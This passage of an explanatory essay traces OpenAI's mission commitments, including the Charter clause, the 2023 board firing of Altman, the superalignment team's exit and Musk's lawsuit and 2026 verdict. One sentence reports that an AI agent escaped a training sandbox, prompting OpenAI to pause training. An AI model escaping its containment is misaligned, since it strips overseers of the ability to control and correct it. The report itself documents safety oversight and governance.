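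Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the arrangement two months later. Under the terms they announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that wording that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The expert panel presumably has nothing left to do. It would have been of limited help with the stop-and-assist clause anyway, since it was meant to check OpenAI's claims about itself, but it offered a model of how outsiders could settle whether someone had built AGI.

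### The principles of April 2026

The day before the new Microsoft terms, with the trial of Musk's lawsuit about to begin, OpenAI published a new list of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Below that, it lists five principles (democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability), which do not include the stop-and-assist clause.

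The nearest equivalent is in the passage on resilience, where Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious safety or societal problems. This is broader than the 2018 promise in that it covers several partners and doesn't require any of them to be ahead. But OpenAI would give up much less. The collaboration comes "before proceeding further with our work", so OpenAI would pause with the others and then carry on, whereas in 2018 it had promised to stop competing.

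There is a respectable argument for the change. Altman opened the post with a choice between a future where a few companies control superintelligence and one where that power is decentralised among people. Earlier that month, Desmarais reported, Altman had written on his personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was for nobody to have the ring. Someone who believes this should be wary of a promise to help one project reach AGI first, however well-meaning it is. But OpenAI was already worried about concentrated power when it made the promise in 2018.

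Altman did not make this argument about the clause. He wrote that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", and gave the hypothetical example of a future period in which it might have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. He mentioned neither the Charter nor the missing promise, so readers had to compare the two documents to notice the omission, as Desmarais did. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the German technology site heise online made a broader comparison and found that OpenAI had moved its emphasis from the long-term risks of AGI to present-day questions of power and prosperity.

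OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the Charter. Desmarais concluded that the company will no longer step aside for a safer project, which may be a fair guess about its intentions. But the Charter is still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, and the 2025 restructuring terms require the company to keep publishing it. Willison found that the wording had not changed since at least March 2019. OpenAI therefore has two public lists of principles for the same mission, and only the older one contains the promise. It could end the confusion by saying whether the clause still applies, which is the kind of openness Altman promised.

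### The limits proposed in November 2026

By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was again warning about an AI race. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described its appeals in early September, and within days the four biggest AI labs had endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). That month OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later said it had done this "at a real competitive cost".

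On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not propose a number for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for violations.

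They did suggest perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had argued for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own scores, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Anthropic published its scores in return on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), offered in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to collaborate on shared measures but pointed to weaknesses in this one. Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on perplexity would miss the gains from that stage and could push labs to put more effort into it.

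This exchange had a different purpose, but it bears on the stop-and-assist clause because OpenAI and Anthropic now have some of the information about each other that they would need to tell which is ahead. Kaplan's objection applies here too, because the lab whose model scores better at predicting text may not be the one closest to outperforming people at most work.

The limits proposal and the clause respond to the same fear in different ways. OpenAI now argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious labs are not left behind, whereas in 2018 it was prepared to be left behind if the leading lab was also cautious. OpenAI also views competition more favorably than it did. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post containing the proposal, Altman and Brockman wrote that commercially "competition drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration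 of power". They also acknowledged national and human interests in how AI develops.

The new approach suits a field with several leading labs better, since an agreement covering all of them would slow the whole race, while OpenAI's withdrawal would remove only one competitor. It is also easier to postpone, because each lab can wait for the others to sign. The Charter seems to have played little part in the discussion. Altman and Brockman based their case on human control, and the replies were mostly about measurement and regulation.

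## The firing of Sam Altman in 2023 and the staff who left in 2024

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman and said it was fully committed to the company's mission. Three days later, most of the company's employees accused the board of undermining that mission. OpenAI reinstated Altman within five days of his firing.

### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023, the board announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) said the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre.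 They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he quit as president in response.

The directors gave no example of what Altman had concealed, but they did explain what they were there to do. OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission", they wrote, and the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance that mission and preserve the principles of the Charter. (They dated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity to 2015, although OpenAI first published that sentence in 2018.)

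The directors who fired Altman had a strong legal basis, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation had contained the same sentence about AGI since 2020. In the 2026 trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Elon Musk, testified that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

The board had much less control over the company in practice. It appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, but she pushed to bring Altman back. On 19 November it replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. On 20 November employees sent the board a letter demanding that it resign. Hetzner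 and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever now deeply regretted his role and was threatening to quit.

The other directors held out a little longer. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a person with direct knowledge of the talks said the directors were ready to test whether the employees would really leave, while investors explored legal action against the board. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on 21 November, Pacific time, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined him.

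### The employees' letter

The letter had 599 signatures when it became public, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees soon signed, according to Silicon Republic. Sutskever also signed. The employees wrote that the way the board fired Altman had "undermined our mission and company", according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They also complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations, as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported.

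The most damaging accusation in the employees' letter, as quoted in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, was that the board had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The employees didn't argue against this statement and seem to have thought it was obviously absurd.

Employees also made their own claim about the mission. The executives had proposed that the directors resign in favour of a qualified board, as the path that "would best serve our mission, company, stakeholders, employees and the public". The mission is one of five interests in that list, but the agreement employees had signed about the Charter put it first. Employees had no legal authority to decide what the mission required, but that doesn't make them wrong about it, and they knew OpenAI's daily work better than any outside director did.

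Employees also had a lot of money at stake. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire most of OpenAI's staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares, according to court exhibits described in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. That is more than $30 million per employee on average. Employees could sincerely believe that saving OpenAI was good for humanity, but they stood to lose a lot of money if they concluded the opposite.

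Critics alleged that the directors had outside loyalties too. Fortune (2023) reported that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed their "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that is often cautious about building AGI. OpenAI's lawyer later raised Toner's past link to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker formerly associated with Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, helps run Anthropic. Neither the equity nor these connections show who was right about the mission.

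### Whether closing OpenAI could have served the mission

Toner explained the remark in a December 2023 Wall Street Journal interview, which Fortune summarised. An OpenAI lawyer had told her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal duties of care and loyalty) unless she resigned immediately. She saw this as intimidation and insisted that even OpenAI's destruction might be consistent with the mission. She reasoned that the nonprofit's mission did not "by definition" need the for-profit arm to succeed, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*.

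Sutskever testified in October 2025 that executives had told the board at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". Asked if he agreed, he said he could imagine the answer being yes in extreme hypothetical circumstances, but that at the time it was "definitely 'No'".

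On either account, Toner was responding to a threat, and the employees left that out of their letter. Her claim was about what the mission allowed, and it doesn't show that the board wanted OpenAI to collapse. The board had appointed two interim chief executives in three days to keep the company running.

The Charter supports her position, since it allows OpenAI to fulfil its mission by helping someone else. The lawyer's warning was therefore too simple if it meant that a director of the nonprofit must always keep the company alive. But the directors still had a duty of care, and control of the company was by far the nonprofit's most valuable asset. The Charter also supports the employees, since OpenAI wrote there that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI turned out.

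Whether closing OpenAI would have served its mission depended on what replaced it, which that week was likely to be Microsoft. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, and it had no charitable purpose. If most of the staff had followed Altman there, the same people could have built much the same systems without a nonprofit board above them. To justify letting OpenAI collapse, the directors needed to show that the work would be slower or safer elsewhere, or that Altman was so dangerous in charge of OpenAI that even this outcome was better. They also needed to explain why a negotiated compromise wouldn't work, and they did none of this publicly.

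The best reply on the board's behalf is that a nonprofit board that can't remove its chief executive doesn't protect the mission much, so the public would have lost less from OpenAI's collapse than it seemed. Altman came close to conceding that the board couldn't remove him. According to California Insider, he said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure in its own right. At the trial he added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors.

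The board also considered merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks soon failed because of what he called practical obstacles. Marketing AI Institute reported that he had said Toner suggested the merger, and that she publicly disputed this. A merger would have been much easier to defend by appeal to the mission than a collapse, because OpenAI's work would have gone to another lab that said it put safety first. It would also have resembled the help promised in the stop-and-assist clause, even if the clause's conditions weren't met.

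### The outside review and the sworn testimony

The departing directors agreed to leave only if Altman was investigated, according to a New Yorker article reposted by Really Duck Soup (2026). The article quotes a text in which Altman proposed the new board to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, adding "and then bret handles the investigation". McCauley said in her deposition that she had doubted whether Bret Taylor could be impartial about Altman.

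The new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement had accurately given the board's reasons, and that the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It concluded that they had the discretion to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

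OpenAI announced its full confidence in Altman and put him back on the board, which went further than its published findings. A board can have good reasons to dismiss someone it isn't obliged to dismiss, and the summary contains no finding on whether the firing served the mission. According to Tech Brew's account of the New Yorker investigation, WilmerHale produced no written report, so outsiders couldn't check the findings. Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) quotes a joint statement in which Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

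Musk's lawsuit put much more of the story on the record, although the jury decided it on timing without reaching his allegations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The biggest change concerned safety. Toner had said in 2023 that the firing was about trust and not about AI safety, and WilmerHale agreed. But McCauley confirmed in her deposition that six issues had contributed to the decision, and four of them involved safety oversight:

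- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told the board that its safety reviewers had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, which was untrue.
- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a safety review.
- He had claimed that the legal department said GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, didn't need one.

The other two were Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release and a false claim that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.

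Murati supported the point about GPT-4 Turbo. She testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, and that she did not believe him, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). Altman disagreed with the witnesses who said he had lied or misled them, The Mendocino Voice reported.

Both accounts of the firing can be true. The directors had concluded that they couldn't trust Altman to tell them whether anyone had checked a model's safety, not that a particular model was dangerous. The board had to make sure that AGI benefited humanity, and it depended on its chief executive for much of what it knew. Dishonesty about safety checks was therefore a problem for the mission even if every model was safe. Schizer argued much the same, assuming Musk's lawyers could prove the facts. If the board had said this in November 2023, employees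 would have had a specific allegation to answer.

Other testimony helped Altman. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and that the firing was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. Murati, like the employees, wanted Altman back. She accused him of "creating chaos" but supported his return because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. She also thought the board's process could not be trusted, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

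### Jan Leike's resignation and the 20% pledge

In July 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. The team was supposed to find a way, within four years, for people to keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its existing computing resources, according to Fortune (2024). Both leaders resigned in May 2024.

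Leike explained his reasons on X. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research, but he had long disagreed with its leaders about its "core priorities", as quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Goldman (2024), he urged the remaining employees to act with the gravity their work required and said he believed they could change the company's culture.

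Within days, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised resources, citing sources familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary of that reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips used to train AI, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

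These figures need care because OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in 2023, not of what it acquired later. If it had 100 units then and 1,000 a few years later, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI could also have planned to supply most of it towards the end of the four years. But this doesn't explain why it refused the team's requests in the first year, and it dissolved the team after ten months, with more than three years of the pledge left. The sources were unnamed, but their account fits Leike's public complaint. OpenAI probably did not keep the promise.

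OpenAI's public reply did not rebut the figures. On X, Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment on the 20%. It folded the team's work into its broader research, Goldman reported. In a 2026 interview with the New Yorker, Altman said that much of traditional AI safety didn't suit his "vibes". He promised only that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.

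Other safety researchers also left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April 2024. By late August, the co-founder John Schulman and at least seven other researchers had followed, according to Fortune (2024). People leave companies for many reasons, so these departures alone don't show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The researchers also had far less leverage than the employees of November 2023, who threatened to leave all at once and could have taken the company's value with them.

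Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left after the company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team. She testified at the trial that OpenAI's mission had attracted her, and that the company would struggle to achieve it without work like her team's. OpenAI's side asked whether she understood that developing AI required massive computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is much easier to defend if the mission is to ensure that AGI goes well than if it is to build AGI.

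## Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

The directors who fired Altman and the employees who wanted him back both appealed to OpenAI's mission, but no court ruled on their dispute. Musk asked a court to rule on how OpenAI had used its mission throughout its history. He first sued in California state court in February 2024 for breach of contract, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its founding aims as a nonprofit (Fortune, 2025). He withdrew that suit and filed a new one on 5 August 2024 in federal court in Oakland, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. By November it contained 26 claims. Some had little to do with the mission, such as an allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft had pressed investors not to fund competitors. xAI, one of those competitors, was a plaintiff alongside Musk.

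### How a donation could become a trust

A contract claim was awkward for Musk because he had never signed a contract with OpenAI, so he relied mainly on his donations. He said he had given the money for a specific charitable purpose, on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Under this theory, the gifts created a charitable trust, so OpenAI's leaders had to use the money, and whatever they built with it, for that purpose and could not turn it into a business that made them rich.

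California law gave Musk some help, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A donor can make a conditional gift, which the charity forfeits if it breaks the condition, but the document that makes the gift has to provide for this expressly. Musk had no such document. However, courts prefer to read a gift as a trust, which doesn't need a forfeiture clause. If a donor proves a trust, the charity keeps the money but has to use it as promised.

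The donations also gave Musk standing to sue. State attorneys general normally police charities, and Musk had left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Gonzalez Rogers found that, as an outsider, he could sue only if he had an interest in OpenAI's assets. Following what she called the modern trend, she accepted for the purposes of that early motion that a donor who creates a trust has such an interest. She dismissed his separate claim over self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a charity's directors have a personal financial interest. The Californian statute lets only certain people sue over that, such as current members and directors, and Musk was no longer either.

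Accounts of how much Musk gave OpenAI differ. Gonzalez Rogers put it at more than $44 million in March 2025 and called the donations undisputed, and Fortune (2025) rounded the sum to $45 million. By the time of the trial, the usual figure was $38 million. The lower figure seems to cover the money he donated, which reached OpenAI through an intermediary, while the higher one probably includes other support. OpenAI said his direct donations ended in 2017, but when he resigned from the board the next year, he wrote that he would keep paying OpenAI's rent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The difference did not affect whether OpenAI was liable, since a gift of either size can create a trust.

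### The "toss-up" ruling of March 2025

Musk, xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps things as they are until a case is decided. They wanted the judge to stop OpenAI from taking any further step towards becoming a for-profit company and from discouraging investment in its competitors. To get such an order, plaintiffs generally have to show that they will probably win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that could not be repaired later, that fairness favours them and that the order would serve the public.

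Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2025. She was unconvinced by the competition claims. xAI's evidence that OpenAI had warned off investors consisted largely of three newspaper articles, and xAI had not denied raising more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

She took the charity claim much more seriously. Musk had no gift agreement, but he had submitted emails and some of his later posts on X. In June 2015 Altman had described his plan for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk had answered, "Agree on all." In April 2016 Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that the power of AI would be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". These emails show a shared purpose, but neither made his donations conditional on it. None of the emails the judge summarised uses the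 term open source. Musk had also agreed in January 2016, in the exchange with Sutskever, that OpenAI could become less open, so the first of his two terms had much weaker support than the second.

Musk came closest to setting a condition on his funding in September 2017, when he was annoyed at talk of a for-profit structure. He told the others to do something on their own "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

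This shows that Musk cared about the legal form and that Altman knew it. But if Musk's direct donations ended in 2017, he had probably given most of the money before he made the demand, and a donor can't add a condition to a gift after giving it. Altman also expressed enthusiasm, not the firm commitment Musk had asked for.

OpenAI had argued there was no evidence that it had sought Musk's donations on the basis of these commitments. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and called the emails "highly suggestive". She weighed them against OpenAI's evidence that Musk had considered turning the organization into a for-profit company himself. She called whether he was likely to win "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

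On the other parts of the test, she leaned towards Musk if a trust existed. She relied on the clauses about private gain and open source in the certificate of incorporation, and concluded that an order protecting those aims would benefit the public. Altman and Brockman had renounced any intention of enriching themselves through OpenAI, so she saw nothing unfair in temporarily requiring it to keep its existing structure.

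Musk's lawyers had more trouble describing the harm. They first told the judge that OpenAI had gained a competitive advantage over xAI by raising tax-subsidised money and then moving the technology into for-profit companies. She asked whether they meant that people shouldn't be able to take a tax deduction for a donation that later funds a business, which shifted the claimed harm from xAI to taxpayers. They agreed, and she accepted this as serious and irreparable harm.

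On 10 February 2025, the week after the hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer from Musk and other buyers of about $97.4 billion for all its assets. OpenAI told the court that Musk couldn't both forbid any transfer of the assets and try to acquire them. Musk's side called the offer "entirely irrelevant". Gonzalez Rogers didn't need to settle this, but she noted that the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm. A charity may sell its property for full value and spend the proceeds on its purpose, so a bid doesn't in itself betray the charity. However, Musk had asked her to block any transfer of material assets, and his own offer would have transferred all of them.

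Gonzalez Rogers offered an early trial on the charity claim alone because of the public interest in it. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that Marc Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, accepted at once. OpenAI (2025) welcomed the decision as a rejection of Musk's attempt to slow the company down. It quoted her finding that he had not shown he was likely to win, but did not mention that she had called the question a toss-up.

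A month later she scheduled the trial for March 2026 and put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). OpenAI (2025) countersued, accusing Musk of press attacks, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid", and of trying to seize the lead in AI "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". OpenAI was now also appealing to the original mission, presenting Musk as the one who had abandoned it. In August Gonzalez Rogers allowed the counterclaims to go ahead, according to The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*.

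### Brockman's private note

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when there is no real dispute about the facts that matter. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 15 January 2026. She found the evidence on Musk's two terms unclear and left it for a jury to weigh, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). OpenAI had also argued that Musk could not enforce any terms because he had given his $38 million through an intermediary. She rejected this argument because it would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Many wealthy people give through intermediaries, so the ruling may also matter to donors with no interest in AI.

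The most striking new evidence concerned Brockman. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk by email that Brockman would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Two months later Brockman wrote in a private note that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By "b-corp" he presumably meant a benefit corporation, the kind of company that OpenAI's business became in 2025.)

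Musk's side read the note as a confession. Toberoff said the ruling confirmed there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances" to Musk. The note shows that Brockman thought a for-profit company was a real possibility within months, and that he understood how a promise would look afterwards. It also shows him deciding not to make one. Whether he misled Musk depends on what he told him, and the email from Zilis relayed a preference to Musk secondhand. The more serious problem for Brockman is that he seems to have known Musk wanted a commitment and let him go on without a clear answer.

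The note would have helped the fraud claims most, and Gonzalez Rogers had let those through to trial too. But Musk dropped them on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and for unjust enrichment, meaning they had unfairly profited at his expense. A third claim accused Microsoft of knowingly helping the breach. The judge had already dismissed an unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because Musk had no contract-like relationship with the company.

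### What Musk wanted in 2017

OpenAI's main response was that Musk had been willing to give up the nonprofit form as long as he was in charge. For about six weeks in August and September 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed a new structure for OpenAI, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. They needed billions of dollars to build their AI and couldn't agree on how a nonprofit would raise the money. Law360 reported that, according to trial evidence, they also disagreed about whether Musk would have "unilateral control" over any for-profit entity set up to fund the nonprofit.

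Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control of the company and, when they refused, stopped funding it, tried to fold it into Tesla, and eventually left it to fail. OpenAI had been making this case publicly for some time. In its March 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that Musk's own emails showed he wanted to merge a for-profit OpenAI into Tesla, and acknowledged that he had been right in 2017 that the structure needed to evolve.

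According to Daily Journal's summary of his testimony, Musk said he had lent the venture his time, money and reputation, and left after the others decided to start a for-profit company and wouldn't grant him a fair share of the equity. This hurts his case more than anything OpenAI alleged, because a donor for whom the nonprofit form was a fundamental term should have objected to the company itself, regardless of his own stake.

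The emails from those weeks can support either man. When Zilis described Altman and Brockman's proposed structure, Musk replied that it was "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. In September he demanded that they either leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Sympathetic readers will see a donor who accepted that the others could get rich as long as they did it elsewhere, while unsympathetic readers will see a man who lost an argument over control and then insisted on the nonprofit form because it kept anyone else from having the company. Both readings could be partly right, since people often come to believe in a principle when it suits them.

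The 2017 talks count against Musk mainly on the first step of his argument, about what the founders had agreed, because they are evidence of the terms he had attached to his gifts. They matter less to whether OpenAI later did wrong. If the gifts did create a trust, Musk could not have released the others from it by wanting a share of the business himself. Similarly, if a woman gives a hospital money for a free clinic, the hospital can't use it to build a private surgery wing just because she once offered to run the wing.

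If OpenAI's nonprofit form had been a binding promise, then Altman and Brockman, like Musk, were discussing a breach of it in 2017. Their defence depended on the form having been negotiable for everyone from the start, but a year before those discussions OpenAI had told the tax authority that it had no plans to develop commercial products.

### The two cases at trial

The trial opened on 27 April 2026, and more than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days. Berg (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that both sides had agreed that month to split the trial into liability and remedies phases, with a jury giving the judge a non-binding verdict on liability. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in what he called ill-gotten gains, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

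Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, summed up the case as "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. As evidence that the gifts had come with terms, Musk's side cited a 2015 exchange in which Altman texted Musk to ask for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they had to discuss governance first, because he did not want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

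This exchange is better evidence for Musk than the 2017 emails, because it came before he gave the money and Altman's description reads like an answer to his concern. But a donor who asks about governance may want either a guarantee about an organisation's purpose or a say in running it, and OpenAI's whole case was that Musk wanted a say.

Musk's lawyers then turned to the financial interests involved. The nonprofit had transferred its intellectual property and employees to the for-profit company in exchange for a stake in it, while Microsoft invested $13 billion. Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion. Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the fusion start-up Helion Energy and the chip maker Cerebras, both of which had since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. Brockman testified that the mission was his first priority, and Molo confronted him with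 his journal from the early years. In one entry he had considered how he might make a billion dollars, and in another he had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out of it.

That last entry is evidence of how Brockman thought the founders should treat Musk. It is weak evidence of what they owed the public, since a for-profit company that included Musk would have departed just as much from the nonprofit form.

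OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations had no conditions attached and weren't specific enough to create a trust. OpenAI had also spent the money years before he sued. The lawyers pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was now worth about $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. Whether that answers Musk's complaint depends on what the charity was for. The nonprofit has done extremely well if its purpose was to have money to spend on the public's behalf, but if its purpose was to develop AI without investors, it gave that up in exchange for a very valuable stake.

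The defence also said that Musk had sued to hold back a competitor after failing to control OpenAI. According to AI Law Wiki, Musk conceded under cross-examination that xAI had "partly" trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI added a formal defence of unclean hands, under which a court may refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. It based this defence on Musk's attempts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

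In closing, Molo told jurors that the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman, whose honesty he had attacked with hours of testimony about the 2023 firing. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates". She exaggerated, because Brockman's journal and the emails of 2015 and 2017 did support Musk's claim that the founders had talked to him about staying a nonprofit and had private doubts about it. But they didn't establish that anyone had agreed to make nonprofit status a condition. Molo's attack on Altman had a similar gap, since Altman could have misled his board in 2023 and still be right about what Musk had asked for in 2015.

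Jurors heard very little about whether OpenAI's technology was good for humanity. Each side accused the other of not caring enough about safety, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on it. She would not let Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher testifying as an expert witness, use the word "extinction". She said there might one day be a trial about whether AI harms humanity, but "that is not this trial". Outside the jury's hearing, she called the trial a gigantic irony, because Musk was complaining about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company in the same field.

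This was a reasonable way to run a case about donations. It also meant that the court would at most have decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken the terms of a gift, not whether OpenAI had kept to its mission in the broad sense of making AGI benefit everyone.

### The verdict

The jury began deliberating on the morning of 18 May and took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Jurors had 17 pages of instructions, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026), and a verdict form with eight questions. They needed to answer only two of them, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). While they deliberated, the judge began hearing evidence on remedies. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had spent an hour explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, roughly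 3,500 times the amount donated, when the clerk announced that the jury had finished.

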